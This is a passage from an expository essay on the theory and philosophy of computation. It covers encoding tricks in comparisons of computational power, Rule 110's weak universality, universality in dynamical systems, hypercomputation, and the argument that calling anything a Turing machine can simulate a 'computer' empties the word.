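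The circle is a serious problem for defining "computable" from scratch, but less so for comparing systems. Turing machines work on strings of symbols, so we can define them first and then require every translation to be Turing-computable. This excludes the notation in the table but still allows the search through pi, because a Turing machine can multiply 6 by 7 and then look for 42. Computable translations cannot take a system past the upper bound on its power, but they can make a weak system reach the lower bound.

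### Models that are stronger than themselves

Even a harmless-looking encoding can increase a system's power. A counter machine stores whole numbers in counters, and it can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or check whether it is zero. Machines with three counters can compute every Turing-computable function of one whole number, but machines with two cannot even square their input. Marvin Minsky showed that two counters are enough if each number n is encoded as 2ⁿ. One counter can then hold several numbers as exponents, in the form 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ, and the machine adds 1 to a by doubling that counter, using the second for temporary storage. A two-counter machine cannot compute 2ⁿ from n, so the encoding has to supply this step. The step is simple compared with what the machine can then compute, and computer scientists generally accept the result.

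The example also shows that people compare models of computation inconsistently. Two counters are weaker than three if we compare the functions the machines compute directly, but equally powerful if we compare what they can simulate. Boker and Dershowitz show that switching between these methods leads to contradictions. Let E be the set of functions described earlier that work only on even numbers, and let O be the matching set for odd numbers. E can simulate every computable function, and O contains only some of them, so by the usual reasoning E is strictly more powerful than O. By the same reasoning, O is strictly more powerful than E, which would make each set strictly more powerful than itself.

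Boker and Dershowitz show that this can happen even if the encoding must pair all the inputs of the two models one to one, with no spare codes. Suppose the whole numbers are written in rows, with 0 in the first, 1 to 3 in the second, 4 to 8 in the third and so on. Model A can jump from any number to any chosen place in a later row, and model B can make all the same jumps except those to the first place. If the encoding moves every number one place along its row, with the last going round to the front, a jump to the first place becomes a jump to the second. B can therefore simulate A, although it lacks infinitely many of A's functions.

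Their solution drops the first method and judges power by simulation alone, as in the definition given earlier. E and O are then equally powerful. Boker and Dershowitz call a model complete if no encoding lets it simulate a larger set of functions that includes its own. E and O are Turing complete, since they can simulate every Turing machine, but they are not complete in this sense. Turing machines are, so no encoding lets them simulate a stronger model.

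The deviant notation in the table is not a counterexample, because Turing machines that use it can decide which machines halt on a blank tape but can no longer add 1. To match a stronger model, Turing machines would have to compute a new function and still compute all the old ones under the same encoding. Adding 1 is one of the old functions, so Shapiro's condition on notations follows from the comparison itself.

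This protection depends on outputs being encoded the same way as inputs. Boker and Dershowitz give an example with devices that either answer yes or run for ever. The code for n is 2n if program n halts on every input, and 2n + 1 if it does not. A device can then read from the last binary digit whether program n always halts, and it can ignore that digit when answering any question it could answer before. It never has to compute the digit because it never outputs an encoded number. One remedy they suggest is to require that the simulating model can list exactly the numbers that serve as codes, which no Turing machine could do here.

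### Rule 110 and its infinite background

Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 is universal, and Cook published the proof in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004). Two features of the proof have caused argument. It uses several translations, some of which Cook's *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) explains in detail. The first translation turns a Turing machine into a tag system, which works on a row of symbols. At each step, the tag system reads the first symbol, deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front, and adds the string its rules give for the symbol it read to the end.

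The second translation leads to a cyclic tag system, which uses only the symbols Y and N and cycles through a list of strings. At each step it deletes the first symbol in the row, adds the current string to the end if that symbol was Y, and moves to the next string in the list. Suppose the original tag system has the symbols a, b and c and deletes two symbols at a time. Cook writes a as YNN, b as NYN and c as NNY, and the list starts with the strings to add for a, b and c. If the first symbol is b, its Y is reached when b's string is current, so that string is added to the end. The next three strings in the list are empty, so the tag system's next symbol is deleted without adding anything.

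Finally, Cook builds the cyclic tag system out of gliders. In Rule 110, these are disturbances in a striped background called the ether, rather than patterns crossing empty space as in the Game of Life. The ether repeats the cells 00010011011111 forever, and each step shifts it four cells to the left. The gliders in the middle represent the row of Ys and Ns. More gliders keep arriving from the right, carrying the list of strings, and others arrive from the left at regular intervals to fix new symbols in place. The Esolang wiki page *Rule 110* notes that this requires two different repeating patterns, one extending forever to the left and the other to the right. According to the same page, nobody knows whether the rule is Turing complete if it starts from a finite pattern.

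Systems that need such a background are called weakly universal. In a mailing-list discussion, *Is Wolfram and Cook's (2, 5) Turing machine really universal?* (2012), Cook reserved "strong" universality for machines that start on a tape that is blank except for a finite part, and wrote that nobody had proved or claimed it for Rule 110. The very small machines in Neary and Woods's *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) are also only weakly universal, because they simulate Rule 110.

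If any infinite background were allowed, it could contain the answers to the problem being solved. For example, cell n could hold a 1 if the nth Turing machine halts and a 0 if it does not, and a simple device could move to the right cell and read the answer. A repeating background cannot hold such a list, because one short stretch determines the whole of it. A Turing machine's blank tape is itself a repeating pattern, with a period of one square. Rule 110's repeating background therefore does not supply answers, but it does keep supplying the list of strings, which a strongly universal system would have to supply itself.

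Rule 110 also never halts. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) notes that Turing machines which simulate the rule have no way to halt, or to accept some inputs and reject others, and criticises a survey of such machines for treating this as an afterthought. An observer therefore has to choose an event that counts as the end of the computation. Cook showed that no general method can tell whether a given glider will ever appear, so the observer can choose the glider's appearance as that event. Recognising a glider takes very little computation, so the observer is not performing the computation attributed to Rule 110.

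A separate dispute concerned a Turing machine with two states and five symbols that simulates Rule 110. In a draft, Hughes (2012) pointed out what seemed to be a critical gap in the proof that this machine is universal, and filled it. Hughes objected that the published example showed the machine simulating only plain ether, whereas the proof needs rows that contain all the gliders. Cook (2012) replied that those rows also contain plenty of plain ether, where the machine's head can turn round just as it does in the example. The machine is weakly universal either way, and the dispute was only about whether the original argument was complete.

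### Definitions for dynamical systems

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and a rule that takes each state to the next. Examples include mathematical models of fluids and planets, and cellular automata such as Rule 110. Most dynamical systems have no obvious input, output or halting state, so researchers have had to define what it means for one to be universal. Delvenne, Kůrka and Blondel note in *Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems* that there is no agreed definition even for cellular automata.

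Their own definition applies to systems whose states are strings of symbols, possibly infinite ones. The observer picks two sets of states, each describable with finitely many symbols, such as all strings that begin with 0110, and asks whether any state in the first set ever leads to a state in the second. More generally, the observer may ask about anything that a finite-state machine could detect as the system runs. The system is universal if questions of some such kind are as hard as the halting problem, meaning that a Turing machine that always halts can translate every halting question into one of them. This translator may be very slow, but it cannot solve the halting problem by itself, so the difficulty has to come from the system.

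For Turing machines, tag systems and counter machines, this definition agrees with the usual one. It excludes systems in which nearby states always stay close together, such as a steady rotation. It admits at least one chaotic system, which counts against the popular idea that computation can happen only at the "edge of chaos", between order and disorder. Pi fails the test. If it contains every string of digits, there is always a place in pi that begins with the first string and leads to the second, so the question always has the same answer and is not hard. Cook's proof does not carry over directly, because it fixes the colour of infinitely many cells, and the observer may specify only finitely many. Delvenne and colleagues impose this limit because nobody could set up a physical system with infinite precision.

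Cotler and Rezchikov (2024), in *Computational Dynamical Systems*, put the limit on the translator. An encoder turns the configuration of a Turing machine, meaning its state, tape and head position, into a state of the dynamical system. The system then runs for a while, and a decoder must recover the configuration that the Turing machine would have reached after one step. Written as a formula, the requirement is

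D(f^τ(x)) = T(s) for every state x that the decoder D reads as s.

Here f is the system's rule, f^τ means applying it τ times, where τ may depend on x, and T is one step of the Turing machine. Decoding an encoded configuration must also give back the original, and both encoder and decoder must finish within a time limit that depends on the configuration's length.

Without the time limit, a clock could simulate any Turing machine. The encoder would store the input and set the clock to zero. After k ticks, the decoder would read the clock, run the Turing machine for k steps itself and report the result. A time limit proportional to the length of the configuration prevents this, because a Turing machine might run for a million steps while using only ten squares of tape, and the decoder would not have time to repeat them.

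Cotler and Rezchikov also define a robust version, in which each configuration corresponds to a small region of states rather than a single point, so slight errors do no harm. They construct a smooth map of a disk that is robustly universal. They let the tolerated error shrink towards zero for some configurations, so their result is compatible with the remark by Cardona and colleagues that no system on a compact space can compute universally in a way that survives small disturbances.

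No map that preserves area on a finite region can be robustly universal, even by this lenient standard. A universal machine can count, so the system would need a separate region for each number, and the map would have to carry each region into the next. Because the map preserves area, each region would be at least as large as the one before it, and infinitely many such regions cannot fit into a finite area. The fluid computers of Cardona and colleagues rely on maps of this kind, so they cannot be made robust in this sense.

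The definition also excludes a large class of strongly chaotic systems, called Axiom A systems. Their long-term behaviour divides into finitely many basic pieces, and a robust memory would need a separate piece for each value it can hold, so these systems cannot even store arbitrarily many different values. This is compatible with the chaotic universal system that Delvenne and colleagues found, because they use a different definition of universality and a broader notion of chaos. Cotler and Rezchikov conjecture that typical smooth systems are not robustly universal either.

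*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) states, for cellular automata, the general rule that translating into and out of a system must be a simpler computation than the one credited to the system. It distinguishes two kinds of universality. A cellular automaton is locally universal if it can run a universal Turing machine in a finite region that grows as the machine uses more tape, with limits on encoding and decoding time. It is globally universal if it can imitate every cellular automaton of the same or lower dimension, over the whole infinite grid at once, using a block of cells for each cell it imitates.

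The Game of Life is universal in both senses. Some reversible automata, which can run backwards and forwards, are only locally universal. They can run a reversible universal Turing machine but cannot imitate automata that erase information. Cotler and colleagues also checked Rule 110's whole chain of translations for hidden computation, which nobody had done before. They proved that the rule is locally universal, with an encoder and decoder that run in polynomial time. Their definition permits the repeating background, so the proof does not settle whether Rule 110 is strongly universal.

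The choice of definition also affects whether universality implies the ability to support self-replication. In the 1940s, John von Neumann designed a cellular automaton that contains a universal computer able to build copies of itself. Cotler and colleagues prove that all globally universal automata can support self-replication, but some locally universal ones cannot. Their example of the latter contains moving heads that work like those of Turing machines and mark the cells they visit. A head halts if it meets another head or enters territory that another head has marked. One head can carry out any computation, but no pattern in this automaton can produce an unlimited number of active copies of itself.

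None of these definitions has become standard. Cotler and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field had lacked a rigorous definition of local universality, although von Neumann and Wolfram had both relied on the idea. The definitions agree that the translator must not perform the computation credited to the system, but they limit it in different ways. The right limit also depends on the computation being tested. A translator whose running time grows only as a power of the input's length is far too weak to replace a universal Turing machine, so a proof that Rule 110 is universal can safely use one. But such a translator can add, multiply and sort by itself, so it is much too powerful for testing whether a thermostat or a rock can add.

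## Calling anything a Turing machine can simulate a computer

All these limits on translation protect the lower bound on a system's power. They stop people from crediting a thermostat or a string of digits with work that the translator has done. Some people drop the lower bound and call a system a computer whenever a Turing machine can simulate it. Nobody then has to ask what the system itself can do, and the word "computer" loses its content in five steps:

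1. A system is a computer if a Turing machine can simulate it, in other words if it is at most Turing-computable.
2. Every physical process is at most Turing-computable.
3. Therefore every physical thing is a computer.
4. A word that is true of everything in a comparison does not distinguish any of those things from the others.
5. Therefore calling a physical thing a computer, in this sense, does not distinguish it from any other physical thing.

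This argument is against the definition and does not show that brains or rivers fail to be computers in some more demanding sense. Its conclusions follow from its premises, so a defender of the definition must either deny that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process or explain what use the word "computer" has if it applies to everything.

### A ceiling without a floor

Turing equivalent systems can all simulate one another, but this definition requires simulation in only one direction. If T stands for Turing machines and A ≤ B again means that B can simulate A, then Turing equivalence requires both A ≤ T and T ≤ A, while this definition requires only A ≤ T. It therefore includes every system that is no more powerful than a Turing machine. These systems fall into many equivalence classes, such as those of the thermostat, the language with bounded loops and Turing machines themselves.

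Two systems that a Turing machine can simulate need not resemble each other. A Turing machine can simulate both a thermostat and the lambda calculus, but a thermostat cannot simulate the lambda calculus. Likewise, if a Turing machine can simulate both a brain and a laptop, we cannot infer from this what the brain can simulate.

A Turing machine whose table tells it to halt at once is among the weakest systems that this criterion counts as computers. It leaves its tape unchanged, so the only function it computes is the one that returns its input. A system that computes nothing is weaker still, but it also qualifies. On Boker and Dershowitz's definition, B simulates A if B can match every function that A computes. If A computes no functions, B has nothing to match, so every system simulates A, including a Turing machine.

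Defining a computer as anything a Turing machine can simulate sets an upper limit on what a computer can do, but no minimum. A paperweight would count as a computer, while a machine that solved the halting problem, if somebody built one, would not, because no Turing machine could simulate it.

Few writers state this definition outright, but several come close. Rapaport tries a series of definitions. Under one, a computer is an implementation of a Turing machine, so a machine that halts at once counts. He then observes that what people now call computers are programmable, and his last definition requires a computer to implement something equivalent to a universal Turing machine, which excludes the machine that halts at once. He also discusses Martin Davis's suggestion, which Davis did not explicitly endorse, that computers are simply devices that "carry out algorithms". The Stanford Encyclopedia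 of Philosophy's entry on the Church–Turing thesis cites Itamar Pitowsky as someone who thinks every finite physical system is a computing machine.

Discussions of the brain sometimes require only that a Turing machine can simulate it. *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (Piccinini, 2007) formulates computationalism as the claim that the functions from neural inputs to neural outputs are Turing-computable. A brain that ignored its inputs would satisfy this claim. Piccinini uses it to test other people's arguments, and ends the paper with a stronger version, which requires neural mechanisms to perform computations that explain mental capacities.

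*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) also explicitly sets no minimum on what a computer must be able to do. Its examples of systems that people view as computers include ant colonies, slime moulds, shoals of fish and ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. It does require a map between the changes in the physical system and the steps of an abstract machine, which is more than just an upper limit on what a computer can do. How much that requirement excludes depends on which maps are allowed.

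### Finite objects and lookup tables

Many objects satisfy the definition whatever the laws of physics are. Every function with finitely many possible inputs is Turing-computable, because a lookup table listing each input beside its output can in principle be built into a Turing machine's rules. For inputs of two binary digits, the machine needs one state before it reads anything, two states to remember the first digit, four to remember both, and a few more to write the answers. Longer inputs need more states, but always a finite number.

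Even the halting problem is Turing-computable when it is restricted to finitely many machines. No Turing machine can decide for every machine whether it halts on a blank tape, but some Turing machine gives the right answer for each of the first trillion machines. Those answers form a string of a trillion zeros and ones, and any such string can be built into a Turing machine. Perhaps nobody will ever find out which machine has the correct string, but a function is Turing-computable as long as a machine that computes it exists.

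A sealed box might have 300 switches whose positions determine whether a lamp lights. The switches have 2³⁰⁰ possible arrangements, so a table of the box's behavior would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows. Nobody could write that table down, but computability theory sets no limit on the size of a finite table, so the box still counts as a computer under this criterion. An inspector could certify it without examining it, because every function from the positions of 300 switches to the state of a lamp is Turing-computable.

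Under this definition, a box also counts as a computer regardless of what is inside it. One box could multiply two 150-digit binary numbers using a program that fits on a page. Another could look up the answer in a table, which would need a row for each of the 2 × 10⁹⁰ pairs of numbers. A third could be full of random connections and compute a function that nobody could describe more briefly than by its table.

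The same reasoning applies to a person if a person's senses can register only finitely many different histories in a lifetime and each history leads to one definite response. On the same assumptions, it applies to a brick. Both assumptions can be challenged, because a push on a brick can vary continuously in strength, and some physical processes seem to give different results when they start in the same way. The claim that every physical process is at most Turing-computable goes further than the lookup-table argument and needs support from physics.

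### Two senses of "simulate"

People often confuse this claim about physics with the Church–Turing thesis. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 2002) argues from Church's thesis that a digital computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps, and therefore a brain. But the thesis covers only what people can calculate by rote, and the evidence for it does not extend to physical systems.

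The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that a digital computer with enough memory and time can compute "any rule-governed input–output function". Piccinini replies that the halting function is rule-governed, but no digital computer can compute it. Jack Copeland coined the name "Church–Turing fallacy" for the idea that, if the mind is a mechanism, the results of Church and Turing imply that a Turing machine can simulate it.

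The claim about physics also depends on the meaning of "simulate". A universal machine simulating an adding machine gets exactly the same sums, while a computer simulating the weather produces numbers that roughly describe what the air will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on physical computation notes that if Turing machines could simulate every physical process exactly, then everything in the universe would be a digital computing system. But scientists' approximate computer models of rivers and planetary systems do not imply that rivers and planetary systems compute.

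The claim that Turing machines can approximate every physical system is trivial unless it limits the errors. A program that predicts 15 degrees for every day of the year is a model of the weather, though a poor one. Piccinini argues that with a limit, the claim is far from true. One obstacle is chaos, the rapid growth of small errors. For example, one chaotic rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. If someone measures the starting number with an error of 2⁻⁵⁰, the error grows to one half after 49 steps, and the prediction is then worthless. Each further step of prediction needs one more binary digit of the starting number. A Turing machine can apply this rule exactly to any digits it receives, but it is difficult to get enough digits by measuring a physical system.

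In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed a version of the claim: a universal computing machine could "perfectly" simulate every finitely realizable physical system. He suggested that a universal quantum computer could do this, but did not prove it. A Turing machine could not, because it moves between separate states, while the states of a system in classical physics form a continuum. Copeland and the philosopher Oron Shagrir later formulated a weaker claim, the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls its truth an open question.

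*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects the use of Deutsch's principle to show that the brain is computable. It argues that processes nobody can model mathematically are not computable, and that the human mind as we experience it is one of them. But the lack of a model does not make the mind uncomputable if it has a finite number of inputs and outputs, because a lookup table then exists even if nobody can find a useful model. The paper is right that Deutsch's principle alone does not show that the brain is computable, because the principle needs evidence as much as the conclusion does.

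### Randomness and real numbers

Philosophers distinguish bold versions of the physical Church–Turing thesis, which cover every physical process, from a modest version, which covers only processes that compute something. The claim in the five-step argument is bold, because it has to apply to objects such as paperweights.

Randomness is a problem for bold versions of the claim that Turing machines can simulate every physical process. Suppose a detector beside a radioactive sample runs for ever, writing 1 for every second in which an atom decays and 0 for every other second, and that the two digits are equally likely. The chance that the first n digits match any particular string is 1 in 2ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Only countably many strings are Turing-computable, and countably many chances of 0 add up to 0, so with probability 1 no Turing machine produces the detector's string.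 If the decays are truly random, which some interpretations of quantum mechanics deny, the sample does something that no Turing machine can reproduce.

It does not follow that radium computes more than a Turing machine, because nobody can use the sample to answer a given question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues for this reason that a random process is not a computation.

Continuous quantities cause a similar problem. In most physical theories, positions and speeds can be any real number. Turing machines can produce the digits of only countably many real numbers, so almost every position is uncomputable. A stone rolling down a hill moves from one uncomputable position to another, and no Turing machine can simulate that exactly.

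A single real number could encode the solution to the halting problem. Let the nth binary digit of r be 1 if the nth Turing machine halts on a blank tape and 0 otherwise. If a rod were exactly r metres long, anyone who could measure it perfectly could read off all the answers. But the fiftieth digit corresponds to a difference in length smaller than a proton, and a measurement that precise would still yield only fifty answers, which a table with fifty rows could store. Several proposals for surpassing Turing machines rely on the same idea, including Hava Siegelmann's neural networks, in which connection strengths can be uncomputable numbers.

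These cases count against the bold thesis in its exact form, but they do not make the definition of a computer any more useful. A laptop's voltages also vary continuously, and random noise disturbs them. If we require a Turing machine to reproduce a thing's exact physical behaviour, neither the laptop nor the stone qualifies, and nothing is a computer. To count the laptop as a computer, we have to ignore the noise and the exact voltages and consider only the input and output digits. But we can do the same for the stone. We can push it left or right and record only which way it moves. That is a function with two possible inputs, and a table with two rows computes it. The definition therefore admits either nothing or everything, and neither version distinguishes the laptop from the stone.

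### Questions about a system that no machine can answer

Some theoretical models in physics have properties that no general method can determine. A quantum system of many particles is "gapped" if a definite step in energy separates its lowest state from the next one. Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that, for a certain family of model systems, deciding which are gapped is at least as hard as the halting problem. Cubitt acknowledges that the models are somewhat artificial.

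Such results raise the possibility that a Turing machine cannot calculate everything about every physical system, but nobody knows whether they extend to realistic systems. Even if they do, a Turing machine might still be able to simulate those systems. For example, a Turing machine can simulate a universal Turing machine step by step, although no Turing machine can tell in general whether the universal machine will ever halt. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) makes the corresponding point about the whole universe. Undecidability would prevent a simulation only if getting from one physical state to the next required solving an undecidable problem.

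Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards came closer to a counterexample in 1981. They showed that a wave obeying the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can start from computable conditions and develop in a way that no Turing machine can approximate to every desired accuracy. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature.

The logician Robin Gandy, Turing's former student, made the strongest argument on the other side. Turing had analysed a person who does one thing at a time, and Gandy (1980) extended the analysis to machines with many parts that work in parallel. He assumed that the parts have a minimum size and come in a limited number of kinds, and that signals have a maximum speed. Only a limited neighbourhood can then affect each part in one step, and there are only finitely many kinds of neighbourhood. A finite table can therefore list what happens in each case, and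 a Turing machine can work through the parts one by one, much as it does with the squares in the Game of Life.

Gandy's argument covers machines that work in separate steps and whose next state local causes determine. He said that it does not apply to continuous systems. Other logicians have since found step-by-step methods that do not meet his conditions, including some whose parts work without a common clock. So his argument makes the claim about physics more credible for machines such as laptops but does not establish it for rivers.

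### Machines that might compute more

A hypercomputer is a machine that computes a function no Turing machine can compute. Whether one is possible depends on the laws of physics. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) notes that each physical theory has its own version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, which can be true for one theory and false for another.

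Suppose a machine takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. It completes infinitely many steps within two seconds. It can solve the halting problem by simulating a given Turing machine and raising a flag if that machine halts. After two seconds, the flag shows whether the machine halts. Brian Davies described how to build something similar in a world that obeys Newton's laws. Each machine does part of the work, then builds a smaller, faster copy of itself to continue. In our universe, the copies would soon have to be smaller than atoms.

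General relativity offers another possible way to compute what a Turing machine can't. In some solutions to Einstein's equations, a computer can travel along a path on which infinite time passes, while an observer reaches a place from which that whole path lies in the past. The observer could then learn, after a finite wait, whether the computer's program ever halted. Spacetime around a huge rotating black hole might have the right shape. István Németi and colleagues think that people might build such a device one day. But a machine that runs for infinite time will break down with probability 1, and the nearest suitable black hole is probably out of reach.

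Standard quantum computers can compute some functions much faster than any known method for ordinary computers, but they can't compute any function that a Turing machine can't. Tien Kieu has proposed a different quantum device that would decide whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. No Turing machine can do this for every such equation. Critics reply that the device would need infinite precision and that its user couldn't tell when it had reached the answer.

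Davis was one of the sharpest critics of such proposals. According to *Martin Davis* (2025), a survey of the logician's work, he argued that they surpass Turing machines only by violating finiteness conditions essential to Turing's analysis. He did not rule out that a future discovery might make an uncomputable quantity physically available. *Provability vs. Execution* observes that nobody has shown a hypercomputer to be physically realizable, but attributes this to the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis cannot be the reason, because in its original form it does not restrict machines. The obstacles are matters of physics and engineering, such as limited precision and the size of atoms.

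It would also be hard to recognise a hypercomputer. A box that correctly answered the first trillion questions about halting might only contain a list of a trillion answers. No finite series of tests could rule this out, so people would have to rely on a theory of how the box works. Wolpert and Korbel report that recent discussion of the physical thesis has turned towards whether anyone could ever confirm that a system computes more than Turing machines do. They add that nobody knows which versions of the thesis are correct, if any.

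The modest thesis has the best support. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a physical process counts as a computation only if people could use it to find values of a function they had specified beforehand. They must be able to set the input, read the output without error and repeat the process, and it must be possible to build a system that finishes without breaking down. Every computing machine built so far computes only Turing-computable functions, and none of the proposed hypercomputers meets all these conditions.

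But the modest thesis does not imply that everything is a computer. The thesis is that if a thing computes, it computes Turing-computable functions, and Piccinini points out that this leaves open whether the solar system, the weather or a brain computes anything. One could still argue that a stone computes nothing, and therefore nothing beyond a Turing machine's power, but counting it as a computer on those grounds would mean counting it as one because it does not compute.

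The five-step argument therefore relies on a claim that is doubtful if it is about exact physical behaviour, unsettled if it is about approximation, and provable if it is about finitely many inputs with definite outputs. If the claim were false, the conclusion would change little. If someone found a hypercomputer, the definition would exclude that one object but still count laptops, livers and paperweights as computers.

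### Measuring what the word tells us

In the early 1950s, the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed a way to measure the information in a statement. The less probable the statement, the more information it gives. If its probability is p, it gives

−log₂ p bits.

A statement with a probability of one half gives 1 bit, and one with a probability of a quarter gives 2. A statement that is certain to be true gives 0.

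According to Romain Brette, in The Transmitter's *The brain in theory an excerpt*, a system is programmable if a user can give it instructions that make it behave in a certain way. A heap of transistors is not programmable, although someone could wire the transistors together to compute any computable function. Suppose a warehouse holds 1,000 objects, 10 of which are programmable, and someone picks one at random. Learning that it is programmable gives −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, and narrows the possibilities from 1,000 objects to 10. Learning that a Turing machine can simulate it gives −log₂ 1, or 0 bits, because that is true of all 1,000.

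A test for programmability would usually reveal less than this, because the answer would usually be no. Each "no" gives only about 0.0145 bits, and the average over all the objects is 0.08 bits, whereas a test for simulability always gives zero. Doubts about whether physics rules out hypercomputers hardly change this result. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that the chosen object was a hypercomputer, learning that it was not would give about 1.4 millionths of a bit.

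These figures depend on what we are comparing. Among functions on whole numbers, only a tiny minority are Turing-computable, so we learn a great deal about a function when we learn that it is one of them. We learn nothing about an object in the warehouse this way, because every object there is Turing-computable. The definition may seem more informative than it is partly because it takes a term that marks an important distinction in mathematics and applies it to things that are all on the same side of that distinction.

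Some philosophers accept that everything computes but deny that this makes computation an empty idea. On their view, a form of limited pancomputationalism, a stone and a laptop compute in the same sense but perform very different computations, and these differences have explanatory value. In *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, Piccinini finds it preposterous to say that rocks, chairs and livers compute in the same sense as digital computers, and asks why nobody has shown a rock performing a useful computation.

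The pancomputationalists' reply is still fair, and it is consistent with the five-step argument. Saying that a chip adds 64-bit numbers is informative because few objects do that. The information comes from the description of what the chip computes. Also calling the chip a computer, in the sense that applies to everything, adds no information.

### Is the claim a law of nature?

A defender of the definition might answer that "every physical process is at most Turing-computable" is a discovery about the universe, and so cannot be empty. The claim may be a law of nature. If it is true, no technology will ever decide the halting problem. Someone who had thought the claim 90 per cent likely would gain about 0.15 bits of information on learning that it was true, and a sceptic would gain more.

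This substantive law about computability describes physics in general, so it doesn't give us a useful way to sort objects. Once we know the law, we learn nothing new from hearing that a particular object obeys it. Conservation of energy is also a great discovery, but a mechanic who hears that an object conserves energy still doesn't know whether it is an engine or a brick.

The defender's answer is better when people disagree about whether a particular object obeys the law. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding involves processes that no Turing machine can simulate. Saying that a Turing machine can simulate the brain is informative in a debate with Penrose, because it contradicts his view. In *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*, the mathematician Richard Elwes lists three options for people who deny that the mind is computable. They can hold that the mind needs some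 extra metaphysical ingredient, that it is a hypercomputer, or that it depends essentially on randomness. Elwes thinks all three are less likely than a computable mind.

If someone shows that a Turing machine can simulate the brain, we learn that the brain shares this property with livers and waterfalls. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't give us a reason to compare brains with laptops.

### Proving one sense and using another

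If "computer" were always used in this empty sense, it would be harmless. The trouble is that the word already has a richer meaning. When people hear that something is a computer, they expect it to store data, follow a program and run new software if someone installs it. An argument can therefore establish the empty sense and then draw conclusions that need the rich one. Philosophers call this an equivocation. Here is an example:

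1. A Turing machine can simulate a stone, so a stone is a computer.
2. Computers can run a spreadsheet.
3. Therefore a stone can run a spreadsheet.

The first line uses "computer" for anything a Turing machine can simulate, and the second uses it for programmable machines. The error is easy to see when the subject is a stone. Replacing "stone" with "brain" and "a spreadsheet" with "new software" leaves the same error in the argument, but some people miss it because they find the conclusion plausible for other reasons.

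The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described the general pattern in 2008, in a series of essays about words. In one example, the dictionary defines a "wiggin" as a person with green eyes and black hair, but people also think of wiggins as criminals. Someone sees that a stranger has green eyes and black hair, calls the stranger a wiggin, and warns everyone about theft. The stranger does fit the definition, but that is no evidence that the stranger steals. Yudkowsky argues that a category is useful when its members share further properties, so that someone who has checked a few properties can infer the rest. Programmable machines form such a category. If a machine is programmable, we can infer that it has some way of storing instructions and that different instructions will make it behave differently. We can't infer either of these just because a Turing machine can simulate it.

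Eliasmith finds a related equivocation in a familiar argument about minds: cognitive systems are computational systems, and Turing machines can completely describe any computational system, so Turing machines can completely describe any cognitive system. In the first premise, a "computational system" is a physical thing that computes. The second premise is true only if the phrase means a set of computations, an abstract pairing of inputs with outputs. A complete description of that pairing leaves out most of what is true of the physical thing, including how long it takes to respond.

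Elwes's essay shows how easily a limit on what a system can compute can be treated as equivalence with a Turing machine. It replies to a writer who objected that the brain is not structured like a Turing machine. Elwes answers that the lambda calculus and cellular automata are not structured like one either, and explains the separation of software from hardware by the fact that computational systems "beyond a certain complexity can all emulate each other". This is true of systems that can simulate a Turing machine and be simulated by one. But the Church–Turing thesis, on which Elwes relies, implies at most that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. To include the brain among systems that can emulate each other, one would also have to show what the brain can emulate. Elwes does not claim to have proved that the brain is a computer, and says the essay is not meant to settle the question.

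Searle objects that the empty sense doesn't answer the question people are asking. When they ask whether the brain is a digital computer, they want to learn how it works, in the way that they learned that hearts pump blood. Searle writes that it is no answer to be told that "brains are digital computers because everything is a digital computer", since that is equally true of the stomach, the solar system and the state of Kansas. Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, similarly finds it unclear what problem is meant to be solved by the theory that all processes are computations.

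In *Computational Modeling vs. Computational Explanation*, Piccinini (2004) concludes that only the most trivial versions of that theory are true, and only the strongest would matter to the philosophy of mind. In his later paper, he applies this to anyone who derives a computational theory of the brain from the bold physical thesis. If the thesis were true, the derivation would work, but it would work equally well for every other physical system. A computational theory was meant to explain what is special about mental processes, so its supporters would still have to look for evidence in the brain itself.

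The simplest way to detect the switch in meaning is to replace "computer" with its definition. "The brain is a computer, so it must run a program" then becomes "A Turing machine can simulate the brain, so it must run a program". The second sentence is no more convincing than the claim that a thunderstorm must run a program because forecasters can simulate it.

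## Rocks, walls and the claim that everything runs every program

A thunderstorm counts as a computer on the definition just discussed because a Turing machine could simulate it. Some philosophers have reached "everything is a computer" by arguing instead that a rock or a wall itself runs programs, including any program a laptop can run, provided that we are free to decide which of its physical states stand for which states of the program. A hypercomputer would not count against this argument, because the argument doesn't assume that every physical process is Turing-computable.

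Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out implementation. Unlimited pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system, or every sufficiently complicated one, implements nearly every computation at once. This is a bigger problem than the definition based on simulation, which still lets us say that one chip adds and another sorts, because we can't distinguish the chips this way if every object runs every program.

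### A rock in the morning sun

The least demanding account of implementation goes back to papers the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s. Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it the simple mapping account. On this account, a system implements a computation if we can label its physical states with the computation's states so that the changes match. Whenever the rules take one computational state to another, a physical state with the first label must be followed by one with the second.

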